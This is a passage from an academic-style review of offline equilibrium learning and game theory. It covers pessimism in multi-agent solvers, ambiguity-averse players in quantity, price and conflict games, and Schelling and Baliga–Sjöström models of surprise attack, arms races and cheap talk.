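The uncertainty terms did little without R2D. With 2,000 equilibrium games, adding them to the ordinary solver raised the average regret from 1.40 to 1.64, although the spread was large. Marking down uncertain rewards therefore wasn't enough in the larger datasets, and the low regrets came from combining it with a solver that accounts for what deviators might gain.

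Moderate caution gave the lowest regret. On 1,000 random games, with R2D and α starting at 0.2, regret was 2.26 ± 0.47 for λ = 2, 2.12 ± 0.27 for λ = 4 and 3.75 ± 0.81 for λ = 6. Without either uncertainty term it was 3.25 ± 1.00, lower than with the strongest penalty. Stronger caution made the predicted payoffs more accurate, but only for the strategies the algorithm had found. Nguyen and Wellman conclude that too much caution keeps the search away from valuable strategies. They tuned the settings on one kind of dataset and tested a single game, so the best values may differ elsewhere.

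### Imitating several equilibria at once

Partial imitation did worst on all three equilibrium datasets, even though the recorded players were good. Nguyen and Wellman's explanation is that a mixture of equilibria need not be an equilibrium in games that aren't zero-sum. However, they had also chosen the amount of imitation using random play and left it unchanged for these datasets.

The first-strike game shows how large the problem can be. Suppose half of the recorded encounters come from the peaceful equilibrium and half from the violent one. A player who imitates the record strikes half the time. If both players do this independently, half of their encounters are one-sided attacks, which never occurred in the data. The two imitators are not in equilibrium, even though the players in every recorded encounter were, because each earns 2 on average but could earn 4 by always striking.

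Imitation can fail even when all the experts play the same equilibrium. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) constructs a game in which equilibrium play never leads to a certain situation, but one player can force it by deviating. The experts' record doesn't show how to respond there, so an imitator may respond badly and make the deviation profitable.

### Low regret without agreement

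Nguyen and Wellman did not measure conflict. Neither the paper nor its supplement reports how often the players reached a deal, how much they earned together or how often they used up all ten turns. They measured success only by regret, which is not a substitute for these measures.

If both players demand every item and never accept an offer, both get zero in every game. A player who accepts still gets zero, because the other has demanded everything, and a more generous offer achieves nothing, because the other never accepts. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so their regret is zero, the best possible score, even though they never agree. COffeE-PSRO's lower regret therefore doesn't show whether its players would reach agreement more or less often, which depends on which equilibria the search finds.

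### Solving games without pessimistic estimates

*Constrained Exploitability Descent* (Lu, Zhu and Zhao, 2025) shows that pessimistic value estimates aren't always necessary. It instead keeps each player's strategy near the recorded behavior. The paper argues that this constraint does less harm in adversarial games than for a single agent, because the best strategy in such a game is often a random mixture. Its players were much harder to exploit than those from an existing pessimistic method. The proof that the method converges requires data on every combination of actions in every situation, but in experiments the method also improved on the recorded behavior when coverage was uneven.

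*Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) fits the payoffs of a zero-sum game by ordinary least squares, then solves the game with a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the learned policy and a fixed reference policy. With n samples, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, compared with 1/√n for earlier pessimistic methods, so cutting it to a tenth takes ten times as much data instead of a hundred times. But this error measures the distance from an equilibrium of the penalized game, which may differ from an equilibrium of the original game. The method also still needs data with unilateral coverage.

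In *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extend the result to games with several moves. They call the effect of the penalty implicit pessimism, because it applies caution to the choice of action instead of to the value estimates. An action that the reference policy almost never takes remains very unlikely unless its estimated value is extremely high.

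*Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games under Unilateral Coverage* (2026) still uses explicit pessimism, in zero-sum games where the players have different information. It finds that the data the learner needs depends on what each player knows.

*Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) proves a similar 1/n result for games that aren't zero-sum, though so far only for those with a single move. Under unilateral coverage, one has to know the equilibrium to check whether the data are good enough to find it. The paper addresses this circularity with a condition on deviations from the reference policy, which the learner knows. The guarantee weakens quickly as the penalty gets lighter, because the error bound contains the factor exp(ηm), where m is the number of players and a larger η means a lighter penalty.

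The first-strike game has one move, so their approach applies to it directly. In the penalized equilibrium, each player's odds of striking are

(reference odds of striking) × exp(η × (value of Strike − value of Wait))

This has the same form as the rule in implicit Q-learning, except that each player responds to the other's new strategy rather than the other's recorded strategy. With η = 0.1, both players strike about 9 percent of the time if the reference policy strikes 10 percent of the time, and about 96 percent if it strikes 90 percent. The algorithm uses the exact payoffs, which are the same in both cases.

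With a lighter penalty, η = 1, there are two stable outcomes under the peaceful reference policy. In one, both players strike about 2 percent of the time, and in the other they almost always strike. The theorem doesn't determine which one the algorithm will find. Under the violent reference policy, the only equilibrium is the one in which both players almost always strike.

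## When worst-case beliefs about others make players more aggressive, and when less

A worst-case belief about an opponent favors attacking in games where attacking works best against someone who also attacks, and waiting in games where it works best against someone who waits. In the equilibria of the last section, players trust their predictions of one another. Economists have also studied players who make the same predictions but aren't sure of them, a condition they call ambiguity.

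### Predictions that players only partly trust

Eichberger, Kelsey and Schipper (2007), in *Ambiguity and Social Interaction*, give each player a prediction about the opponent and a measure of how far she trusts it. The value of a strategy s is

V(s) = λ × (best case of s) + γ × (worst case of s) + (1 − λ − γ) × (expected value of s)

The best and worst cases are the player's best and worst outcomes across everything the opponent could do, and the expected value uses her own probabilities for what the opponent will do. Here λ measures optimism and γ measures pessimism, so γ no longer means the discount on later rewards. The remaining weight, 1 − λ − γ, is the player's confidence in her prediction. She maximizes her expected payoff if λ and γ are both zero, and follows the maxmin rule if γ is 1.

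In an equilibrium under ambiguity, each player assigns probability only to actions that are best responses for the opponent, given the opponent's own doubts. The model therefore determines what each player predicts, while λ and γ are fixed traits of the players. Without ambiguity, this is an ordinary equilibrium.

Doubt can produce outcomes that no ordinary equilibrium allows. In one of Eichberger and colleagues' examples, a firm considers entering a market that an incumbent controls. If it enters, both firms earn d if the incumbent tolerates it and lose L if the incumbent starts a price war. Because a price war would hurt the incumbent too, the entrant correctly predicts that the incumbent won't fight. But if the entrant has no optimism and its γ is above d/(d + L), it still stays out. With d = 1 and L = 4, any γ above 0.2 keeps it out.

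### Competing over quantities and over prices

Eichberger and colleagues then compare two kinds of competition between two firms. In the first, each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price is 1 minus their total output. Each unit costs c to make. The worst case for a firm is that its rival floods the market and drives the price to zero, and the best case is that the rival produces nothing. If both firms have the same λ and γ, each produces

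(1 − γ − c) / (3 − 3γ − λ)

With c = 0.1 and λ = 0, raising γ from 0 to 0.3 lowers output per firm from 0.300 to 0.286, raises the price from 0.40 to 0.43, and raises each firm's profit from 0.090 to about 0.094. The result resembles collusion, but it comes only from each firm's pessimism about what the other will do.

If λ is zero, a firm with pessimism γ behaves exactly like a confident firm whose unit cost is c/(1 − γ). For example, at γ = 0.3, a firm with a unit cost of 0.1 behaves as if its cost were 0.143. Pessimism about a rival can therefore be indistinguishable from a low estimate of what one's own production will earn. Lanzetti and colleagues similarly find that, in a wider class of games, guarding against others' behavior amounts to adding a term to one's own payoff.

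In this example, profits peak when γ is about 0.69, where the two firms together produce as much as a monopolist would. With more pessimism than that, they produce too little and profits fall. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Control* (2026) also finds that returns peak at an intermediate level of caution. In its simulation of four firms over ten periods, the average return was 53.0 at the best level, compared with 48.5 and 46.3 at the two ends of the range tested.

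Pessimism lowers output only when the firms' optimism, λ, is below 3c, and above that level it raises output. With c = 0.1 and λ = 0.4, output rises from 0.346 to 0.353 as pessimism, γ, goes from 0 to 0.3. This happens because the added pessimism replaces confidence in the ordinary prediction, which gives each firm's hope of having the market to itself more relative weight.

In the second kind of competition, firms choose prices for similar products, and the worst case for each firm is that its rival cuts its price to cost. A firm that fears this cuts its own price to keep its customers. In an example from Eichberger and colleagues, the number of units a firm sells is 2 plus its rival's price minus twice its own price. If each unit costs 0.5 and λ is zero, raising γ from 0 to 0.3 lowers both prices from 1.00 to about 0.95 and each firm's profit from 0.50 to about 0.48.

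The same pessimism makes firms compete less aggressively when they choose quantities and more aggressively when they choose prices, because a firm's best reply to a rival's large output is to produce less, while its best reply to a rival's low price is to charge less.

### Complements and substitutes

Actions are strategic complements if each side wants to do more when the other does more, as when competing firms cut prices. They are strategic substitutes if each side wants to do less when the other does more, as when competing firms choose how much to produce. In a conflict, the action is aggression, and more of it by one side hurts the other.

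For two-player games with complements, Eichberger and colleagues prove that pessimism on either side pushes both players' equilibrium strategies in the direction that hurts the other, which in a conflict means more aggression. If there are several equilibria, the most peaceful and the most violent both become more violent or stay the same. Enough pessimism leaves only one equilibrium, which is at least as violent as the most violent one among confident players.

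*Optimism and Pessimism in Games* (2013), a later version of a related paper by two of the authors, separates how much ambiguity a player perceives from how she reacts to it. When there is enough ambiguity, the game has only one equilibrium, and her attitude toward ambiguity determines whether it is good or bad.

These predictions assume that a player's worst case includes everything the opponent could do. Guarino and Ziegler let players rule some actions out, and their predictions are less precise. They prove that every action possible when everyone is known to be optimistic is also possible when everyone is known to be pessimistic, but the reverse does not always hold.

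Substitutes are harder to analyze because a pessimist becomes less aggressive, which gives the other side a reason to become more aggressive, and the total effect depends on which change is larger. An earlier version of the related paper, *Optimism and Pessimism in Games* (Eichberger and Kelsey, 2006), therefore covers only symmetric games in which everyone behaves alike. In those games, pessimism has the opposite effect to the one it has with complements, so it would reduce aggression.

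General predictions can also fail when players learn only from the feedback their own actions produce. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) gives an example in which greater aversion to uncertainty does not change the set of stable outcomes in the expected direction. The expected change does occur under added assumptions, including that players can observe their payoffs.

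### A model of peace-making

Eichberger and colleagues apply their theory to two parties that each choose an effort toward peace between 0 and 1. Full effort by both brings peace, which is worth 1 to each. Otherwise each gets ε times the square of their combined effort, where ε is below 1/4. Each unit of effort also lowers a party's own payoff by c, for example because extremists on its side threaten anyone who negotiates.

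If c is below ε, both players make full effort whatever they believe. If c is above 1 − ε, neither makes any. In between, there are two equilibria, one with full effort on both sides and one with none, and the players' attitudes can determine the outcome.

Suppose a party with no optimism predicts that the other will make full effort. It will do the same as long as

γ ≤ (1 − ε − c) / (1 − 2ε)

With ε = 0.1 and c = 0.5, the peace process survives pessimism of up to 0.5. If threats from extremists raise c to 0.7, it survives only up to 0.25. Optimism can also start a peace process when a party predicts no effort from the other side. If that party has no pessimism, it will still make full effort when λ is above 0.5 for c = 0.5, or above 0.75 for c = 0.7.

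Uncertainty therefore doesn't have to harm a negotiation. Eichberger and colleagues quote Garret FitzGerald, a former prime minister of Ireland, who believed the Northern Ireland peace process could not have got as far as it did without ambiguity about nearly every part of it. In their model, ambiguity helps only parties inclined to interpret it optimistically.

### The first-strike game, chicken and the prisoner's dilemma

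In the first-strike game, the other side's attack is the worst case whether a player waits or strikes. The formula therefore makes a player act as if the chance of an attack were

q = γ + (1 − λ − γ) × p

where p is her actual prediction. She strikes once q is above 1/6. One player with a γ above 1/6 and no optimism is therefore enough to end mutual waiting, because she strikes whatever she predicts, and the other side's best response is to strike as well.

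Optimism has to be much stronger to have the opposite effect. Mutual striking remains an equilibrium unless at least one player's λ exceeds 5/6. A player who gives the best and worst cases a weight of 0.25 each, and so is neither optimistic nor pessimistic overall, always strikes.

The game of chicken has the opposite structure. It is named after a contest in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. One player's payoffs are as follows, and the other's are symmetric.

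| | The other waits | The other strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 6 | 2 |
| **Strike** | 10 | −10 |

A lone attacker gains, but both players lose heavily if they fight. The agent strikes at p = 0.1, where Strike is worth 8 and Wait 5.6, but waits at p = 1, where Strike is worth −10 and Wait 2. The two actions tie at p = 1/4, so an agent with p = 0.1 and no optimism waits once its γ is above 1/6.

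If both players have a γ above 1/4, they both always wait and get 6 each. Without ambiguity, in the only equilibrium where they behave alike, each strikes a quarter of the time and gets 5 on average. But if only one player is that pessimistic, an ordinary opponent takes advantage by striking every time, and gets 10 while the pessimist gets 2. So pessimism on one side makes an attack certain in both games, but in chicken the pessimist's opponent attacks.

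Worst-case beliefs don't change what an agent does in a prisoner's dilemma. For example, if a surprise attack in the first-strike game were worth 12 instead of 8, striking would be better whatever the other side did, so the agent would strike at any γ. Eichberger and colleagues note that players in their model never choose an action that does worse than another in every case.

The gains from striking instead of waiting show why the three games differ.

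| Game | Gain if the other waits | Gain if the other strikes | Effect of more weight on the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-strike game | −2 | 10 | More striking |
| Chicken | 4 | −12 | More waiting |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 10 | None, the agent strikes anyway |

Worst-case beliefs move weight from the first column of gains to the second. They change the decision only if the two gains have different signs. If both were negative, for instance because an attacker always faced heavy sanctions, even an extreme pessimist would wait.

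Having only two actions may make the effects look more abrupt than they would be in practice. Lanzetti and colleagues study a car approaching a family that wants to cross the road, where the car can keep its speed, slow down or stop. In the ordinary equilibria, which include these two, either the car keeps its speed and the family waits, or the car stops and the family crosses. On a scale of pessimism from 0 (no caution) to 1 (guarding against anything), levels from 0.11 to 0.65 leave one equilibrium, in which the car slows down and the family waits. This prevents a collision with little loss. From 0.66, the car stops and the family still waits, so nobody moves.

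Optimism can also benefit the side that has it. Eichberger and colleagues find that a firm's owner gains by hiring an optimistic manager, whether the firms compete over quantities or prices. Appointing an optimistic leader also helps a side in both conflict games if the opponent is an ordinary player who knows about the optimism. In chicken, a leader with λ above 3/4 always strikes, and this threat makes the opponent wait. In the first-strike game, a leader with λ above 5/6 always waits, which reassures the opponent enough to wait too. The optimist gets 10 in both games. But if both sides in a game of chicken appoint such leaders, both strike and each gets −10.

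### Adding pessimism about one's own gains

Conservative learning methods can mark down the value of striking, waiting or both, as earlier sections showed. In the first-strike game, let m again be the markdown on Strike minus the markdown on Wait. An agent without optimism waits as long as

γ + (1 − γ) × p ≤ (2 + m) / 12

At p = 0.1, marking Strike down by 2 raises the limit on γ, the pessimism about the opponent, from about 0.07 to about 0.26. Each further point raises the limit by about 0.09.

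In chicken, the condition is γ + (1 − γ) × p ≥ (4 − m)/16. Both kinds of pessimism now favor waiting, provided the markdown falls on Strike. The table gives the results for p = 0.1.

| Markdown | The agent waits in the first-strike game if γ is | The agent waits in chicken if γ is |
|---|---|---|
| None | at most 0.07 | at least 0.17 |
| 1 on Strike | at most 0.17 | at least 0.10 |
| 2 on Strike | at most 0.26 | at least 0.03 |
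| 4 on Strike | at most 0.44 | anything |
| 2 on Wait | never | at least 0.31 |

The last row could describe an agent trained on the record of a long war. In the first-strike game, it attacks no matter how much it trusts its opponent. In chicken, fear of the opponent can still restrain it, but it takes much more fear than before.

Opponent pessimism also matters in the prisoner's dilemma once a markdown is present. Striking is better than waiting by 2 points against an opponent who waits and by 10 against one who strikes, so its average advantage is 2.8 when the opponent strikes with probability p = 0.1. A markdown of 3 on Strike slightly exceeds that advantage, so the agent waits. Adding opponent pessimism of only γ = 0.03 makes it strike again. Without the markdown, the agent would strike at any γ.

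### A laboratory test

Kelsey and le Roux (2016), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Decision-making*, tested whether people respond to ambiguity in opposite ways in games with strategic complements and games with strategic substitutes. Their 181 participants, in Delhi and Exeter, each played two games of each type, with three options per player. In each game, the theory predicted that pessimists would choose an option that Kelsey and le Roux call ambiguity-safe.

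Most players chose the safe option. Among row players matched with someone from their own location, 63 and 73 percent chose it in the two complements games, and only 13 and 17 percent chose the ordinary equilibrium action. In the substitutes games, 50 and 67 percent chose the safe option. The 50 percent is weaker evidence, because 40 percent of the row players in that game chose an equilibrium that paid both sides equally. For column players, the safe option in the complements games was also the ordinary equilibrium action, so their choices there can't distinguish between the two theories. In the substitutes games, 80 and 77 percent of column players chose the safe option.

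Most choices therefore fit the theory's predictions. But several participants explained that they preferred a definite payoff to a risky one, and someone who dislikes risk might make the same choices without expecting the worst of anyone. Pessimism makes the two firms choosing quantities better off, but the experiment didn't show that it does the same for people when actions are substitutes. In both substitutes games, the outcome predicted for pessimists gave both players lower payoffs than an ordinary equilibrium.

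*The effect of ambiguity in strategic environments* (2022) notes that participants in the experiment were unsure what their opponents would do but knew the outcome of each combination of choices. To compare this with uncertainty about chance, Kelsey and le Roux had them bet between games on balls drawn from an urn. Of the 90 balls, 30 were marked X, and the other 60 were an unknown mixture of Y and Z.

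When all bets paid 100, 73 percent of the participants bet on X, whose odds they knew. When X paid 95 instead, 74 percent bet on Y or Z. For someone who thinks Y and Z equally likely, X then has a slightly lower expected payoff, so most people would not give up even a small amount to avoid unknown odds. The people who chose safe options in the games were, if anything, slightly less likely to choose X. Caution about chance therefore poorly predicts caution about other people, at least for small stakes like these.

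Kelsey and le Roux expected the Exeter participants to be more cautious with opponents in India than with one another, but they found no significant difference. They describe an earlier experiment, by Eichberger, Kelsey and Schipper, in which the opponent mattered more. In both types of game, participants chose safe actions more often against the experimenter's grandmother, who knew nothing about strategy, than against a professor of game theory. Her behavior was harder to predict, but participants had no reason to think she was hostile.

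Other results are mixed. In a public-good experiment by Di Mauro and Castro, people contributed more under ambiguity, as the theory of substitutes predicts. Their partner was a computer, so generosity toward another person can't explain the increase. But Ivanov classified 32 percent of participants in another study as drawn to ambiguity in games, 22 percent as averse to it and 46 percent as neutral. If these participants are typical, the pessimism in these models describes only a minority of people.

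### What makes a dispute one kind of game or the other

*The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) derives the type of game from features of the dispute. Two sides each hold part of a territory and choose whether to challenge the status quo by moving into the other's part. If both do, they fight, and if only one does, the other can concede the land or fight. The winner of a fight takes the whole territory, but fighting harms both sides. A lone challenger has a first-mover advantage, which raises its probability of winning. Its best demand is the largest one the other side would concede rather than fight.

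If the two sides are equally strong and hold equal shares, challenges are complements when conflict does fairly little harm and the first-mover advantage is large. Otherwise they are substitutes. A larger advantage makes it worse to wait when the other side challenges, but it also makes it more profitable to challenge a side that waits. The first effect matters more if a side values the land it already has more than the same amount of additional land.

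Suppose each side values a share s of the territory at the square root of s, so the whole territory is worth 1. By Baliga and Sjöström's formulas, if conflict lowers each side's payoff by 0.1, challenges become complements once a lone challenger's chance of winning a fight rises from 50 percent to about 79 percent. Each side is then more inclined to challenge if it expects the other to. If conflict lowers payoffs by more than about 0.21, challenges are substitutes however large the lone challenger's advantage, so expecting a challenge makes each side less inclined to make one.

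A worst-case belief about the other player has opposite effects on either side of that boundary. With a conflict cost of 0.1 and no first-mover advantage, a player that gives up 0.1 to make a challenge will do so only if it thinks the other is less than 52 percent likely to challenge, so fear of a challenge restrains it. If a lone challenger instead wins 85 percent of fights, a player that gives up 0.32 will challenge only if it thinks the other is more than 49 percent likely to, so the same fear makes it more aggressive.

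The effect on the second side is fairly small, however. Going from complete trust to complete fear raises its gain from challenging by about 0.06 and lowers the first side's by 0.21. So in this model, fear provokes a challenge mainly when a side is already close to making one.

The effect of a worst-case belief also depends on the sides' relative strength. Suppose one side would win 65 percent of fights when both challenge, and moving first adds 32 percentage points to either side's chances. With equal shares and a conflict cost of 0.1, challenges are complements for the stronger side and substitutes for the weaker one, though only just. The same worst-case belief would then make the stronger side slightly more willing to challenge and the weaker side slightly less. If the sides were equally strong, the belief would make both more willing.

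A shift in strength also changes the risk of conflict directly. As a rising power gets stronger, it becomes more willing to challenge and the established power less willing. Baliga and Sjöström show that if each side's share of the land matched its strength before the shift, conflict at first becomes more likely. Once the rising power is strong enough, further gains in strength make conflict less likely, because the established power tends to give way.

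If each additional piece of land is worth more to a side than the last, challenges are always substitutes. This could happen when national prestige depends on holding a whole territory, so that half of it is worth little.

These results depend on the assumption that a player who waits can always avoid a fight by conceding. Baliga and Sjöström point out that if players instead fear surprise attacks that automatically lead to war, their actions could become strategic complements when conflict would be very damaging and striking first gives a large advantage. Each player would then be more aggressive when it expects aggression from the other. The first-strike game fits this case because a player who waits has no chance to concede before the other side strikes. A nuclear standoff could therefore resemble chicken when one side sends troops into disputed land, but resemble the first-strike game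 when radar shows incoming missiles.

Technology can move a dispute from one type to the other. Mobile siege cannon gave attackers an advantage in the late 1400s, and a new design of fort later took it away. A powerful missile defense might turn substitutes into complements by lowering the cost of conflict. In the square-root example, with equal sides and a lone challenger who wins 85 percent of fights, cutting that cost from 0.3 to 0.1 is enough to cause the change. A government that had held back for fear of the other side's next move could then have a reason to move first.

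Governments can also misjudge which game they are in. Baliga and Sjöström note that trench warfare favored the defender in the First World War, but Germany and Britain had believed the attacker still had the advantage. A government that believes this will take its fear of an attack as a reason to strike early, even if waiting behind its defenses would be safer.

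## Doubt about the other side and doubt about one's own gains in models of first strikes

A government may fear an attack only because it thinks the other side fears one too. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, pictures a homeowner who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot or expects to be shot. Schelling built several models of this reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

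### Fear of the other side's fear

His first model resembles the first-strike game. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack h, being surprised −h, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side also has a known chance P of attacking when it shouldn't, for example by mistake. If that is all a side has to fear from the other, it waits as long as the other's P is below 1 − h. With h = 0.5, both sides wait if each has a P of 0.2, and both attack if each has a P of 0.8.

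In this model the fears don't compound. If each side's known chance of attacking by accident is below the limit, each can see that the other has no reason to strike in self-defense, so both wait. If one side's chance is above the limit, its opponent strikes deliberately, and the first side expects this and strikes too. The limit in the first-strike game is 1/6, so both sides wait if each has a 15 percent chance of attacking by accident, but both strike if even one has a 17 percent chance.

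Fears do compound if being afraid makes a side more likely to shoot by accident. Suppose each side's chance of attacking is 5 percent plus half of the other side's chance. Both chances then settle at 10 percent. If the fraction is four-fifths instead of half, they settle at 25 percent, and even a calm player in the first-strike game would then do better to strike.

Schelling found a similar effect in warning systems. A side that is more afraid of attack will usually act on weaker evidence, so it misses fewer real attacks but has more false alarms. A false alarm may lead it to attack, which gives the other side more to fear. If both sides are alike and value peace more than a successful surprise attack, the best agreement under which they have identical systems is to have no warning systems at all. With identical systems, each side is as likely to gain from surprise as to suffer from it, so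 these effects cancel out and only the false alarms matter. Such an agreement would be hard to enforce, because neither side can see how much evidence the other would wait for before acting.

A side can also gain by visibly weakening its own ability to surprise the other. Suppose, in the first-strike game, that the other side has a 30 percent chance of attacking by accident. A player who can surprise it will strike. The other side expects this and strikes too, so both get 0. If attacking a waiting opponent paid the player 0 instead of 8, the player would wait at any p below 1/2 and, in this case, could expect a payoff of 4. Own-value pessimism could have the same effect, since a markdown of 4 on Strike also raises the limit to 1/2. But the other side has to know about the markdown, or it will still expect an attack and strike first.

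### How a few determined armers can lead everyone to arm

Each side in Schelling's first model has a single known set of payoffs, so fear either reverses its decision or leaves it alone. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, show that fear can spread step by step when only a side itself knows what arming would cost it. One side's payoffs are

| | The other holds back | The other arms |
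|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0 | −d |
| **Arm** | μ − c | −c |

Here c is the side's private cost of arming, d is the harm from being the only one unarmed, and μ is the gain from being the only one armed. Every possible cost is below d, so a side that is sure the other will arm also arms. If it thinks the other will arm with probability p, it arms when

c ≤ (1 − p)μ + pd

A side whose cost of arming is below μ arms whatever it expects the other side to do. Suppose costs are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, with d = 12 and μ = 0.1. Only 1 percent of possible opponents are then certain to arm, but that 1 percent risk makes arming worthwhile for any side with a cost below about 0.22, or 2.2 percent of possible opponents. Repeating the reasoning with this larger risk raises the share to 3.6 percent, then 5.3 percent, and by the eighteenth round everyone arms. The average cost to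 each side is 5, although 99 percent of possible opponents would have preferred that nobody arm.

The spread can't stop if

F(c) × d ≥ c for every possible cost c

where F(c) is the share of possible opponents whose cost is c or less. If all of them arm, a side with cost c can expect to lose F(c) × d by staying unarmed. When that is at least c, and there is also some gain from arming alone, the side arms too. Baliga and Sjöström prove that under this condition universal arming is the only equilibrium, however small μ is.

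The condition fails if low costs are rare enough. If the range is still 0 to 10 and d is still 12, but F(c) is (c/10)², most costs are high. With μ = 1, the share of sides certain to arm is again 1 percent, but in one equilibrium the spread stops at about 1.3 percent, because each increase in fear leads very few more sides to arm. The spread also doesn't start if one side's cost is common knowledge and high enough, because it requires each side to distrust the other.

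In the arming equilibrium, everyone correctly expects the other side to arm, so nobody is pessimistic. But pessimism can start or stop the same process, as the first-strike game shows. Suppose each side gets a private benefit from striking, such as prestige, that is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 2.02. About 1 percent of possible opponents would strike even a side that was sure to wait. As each side responds to the risk of being struck, the share that strikes grows to 7 percent, then 42 percent, and finally everyone.

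If the benefit never exceeds 2, nobody wants to attack a waiting opponent, so mutual waiting is an equilibrium. But if both sides are known to put a weight of 1 percent on the worst case, the most eager 6 percent strike, then 42 percent, then everyone. So a very small amount of pessimism about the opponent can set off attacks even when there are no determined attackers to start them.

A markdown on Strike has the opposite effect. With benefits up to 2.02, a markdown of 0.14 on one side's estimate is enough to keep that side from striking first, as long as the other side knows about it. Only the other side's determined 1 percent then attack, although mutual striking is still also an equilibrium. These amounts are small because the benefits are distributed evenly over a narrow range. If few sides were close to attacking, it would take much more opponent pessimism for attacks to start spreading.

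### What talk can repair

Talking before the decision might help, but whether or not a side plans to arm, it wants the other to hold back. If tough sides said they were tough, their opponents would arm, so the toughest would do better to pretend to be peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström prove that if sides with low costs say "Hawk" and sides with high costs say "Dove", the arms race still happens.

They find another equilibrium in which talk does work. With evenly spread costs from 0 to 10, d = 12 and μ = 0.1, their equations give these groups:

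| Group | Cost of arming | Message | What it does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough, 15% | Below 1.53 | Dove | Arms |
| Fairly tough, 5% | 1.53 to 2.05 | Hawk | Holds back if the other also said Hawk, otherwise arms |
| Normal, 80% | Above 2.05 | Dove | Holds back if the other also said Dove, otherwise arms |

The very tough sides say Dove because they want to arm against an opponent who doesn't. The fairly tough sides care most about matching the other side, so they say Hawk to learn for certain what it will do, even though both sides then usually arm. Because the fairly tough sides don't say Dove, there is a gap in the range of costs among the sides that do, and fear stops spreading at that gap.

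Neither side arms in about 63 percent of encounters, compared with none when they can't talk. If μ is 0.001, so that only one possible opponent in 10,000 is certain to arm, the figure is 95 percent. The drawback is that normal sides sometimes trust a very tough opponent. Baliga and Sjöström's historical example is the naval agreement that Hitler signed with Britain in 1935 and did not intend to keep.

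Talk isn't guaranteed to help, because there is always an equilibrium in which everyone ignores it. Baliga and Sjöström also point out that talk can't fix a faulty warning system. It doesn't help either if the advantage of striking first is so large that most players would attack even if they expected the other side to wait.

### Whose worst conduct?

In all these models, the two sides know that nobody else is involved. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) drops that assumption. It starts from the Dark Forest argument, known from a novel by Liu Cixin, that a civilization should immediately strike any other it detects. In Dam's model, an agent has located one other agent and can strike it, collaborate with it or do neither. The first agent wants to survive for as many steps as possible and can never be sure that it has found everyone nearby.

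Suppose the located agent is known to attack in every later step. The deciding agent has a 90 percent chance of surviving a step in which nobody attacks it. Each attack on it succeeds 99 percent of the time, and its own strikes succeed 90 percent of the time. Over the present step and the next two, it can expect to be alive at the start of 2.63 steps if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing, so it should strike if no other agents exist.

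An unobserved agent can reverse this. It might destroy the located agent by itself, then protect the deciding agent if that agent had held back and attack it if it had struck. Dam asks how likely the deciding agent can think it is that some unobserved agent will act at all, by attacking it, helping it or striking the located agent, before the choice becomes open to doubt. The course that looks best against the located agent alone stays best under every such belief only if that probability is at most

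m / (m + a(n − 1))

Here m is the number of extra steps the favored course gives when no unobserved agent acts, a is the chance of getting through a step without being attacked, and n is the number of later steps, which must be at least two. The term a(n − 1) is the most the other course could gain over the favored one, however unobserved agents behave. In the example, m is 0.722 and a(n − 1) is 0.9, so the threshold is 0.445. The formula assumes that the located agent is close enough to respond in the next step and that neither course is known to be fatal.

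| Later steps | Unobserved agents may help or harm | They may harm but never help |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.445 | 0.471 |
| 6 | 0.398 | 0.473 |
| 200 | 0.039 | 0.474 |

Over 200 later steps, a 4 percent chance that someone unobserved will act is enough to put the case for striking in doubt. A helper could in principle keep the agent alive almost indefinitely, while a strike gains it only about seven steps. Without helpers, this threshold hardly changes with the number of later steps. The threshold is higher if unobserved agents are too far away to respond quickly. Over six later steps, it is 76.8 percent if no response can arrive before the fifth step, but Dam stresses that the agent can't know that nobody is closer.

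These are limits on what holds under every belief. An agent that thinks a hidden protector is very unlikely may still have good reason to strike when the chance that someone acts is well above the threshold. The general threshold is also below one half for collaborating and for doing neither, so the result doesn't favor peace either.

Worst-case reasoning by itself doesn't recommend a strike here. With the same chances and two later steps, the answer depends on whose behavior the agent fears:

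| What the agent assumes | Expected steps if it strikes | If it does neither | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The located agent always attacks, and nobody else acts | 2.63 | 1.91 | Strike |
| The located agent is harmless, but hidden agents almost certainly destroy anyone who strikes | About 1.9 | 2.71 | Do neither |
| Hidden agents almost certainly destroy it whatever it does | About 1.9 | About 1.9 | No difference |

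The last row is the most pessimistic, and it gives the agent no reason to choose one action over another. So "assume the worst" doesn't determine what the agent should do until we specify whose worst conduct it should assume.

In the first-strike game, fear that a third party might punish an attacker would also favor waiting, because it lowers the payoff a player expects from Strike.

Hidden agents may not respond in the obvious direction. In one of Dam's examples, a strike reveals the agent to a weak attacker, which attacks it first. A much stronger attacker then expects to find less there and goes elsewhere. Although the agent threatens neither attacker, it can expect 4.87 steps out of seven if it strikes and 1.97 if it does nothing.

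Philosophers disagree about hidden civilizations in a similar way. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, argue that two civilizations that can't communicate may fall into a Hobbesian trap, in which fear makes attacking look safer. Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, reply that finding one civilization nearby would suggest that there are many more and that something keeps them from attacking. If both sides reason this way, they can avoid the trap. Dam notes that Jebari and Asker don't identify what prevents the attacks, while the earlier argument considers only two players. Both conclusions therefore depend on assumptions about agents nobody has observed.

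### Knowing what prevailing is worth

A side can also be unsure what it would gain by winning. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (Sorokin and Winter, 2026) studies what happens when each side can estimate that gain more accurately without becoming more optimistic on average.

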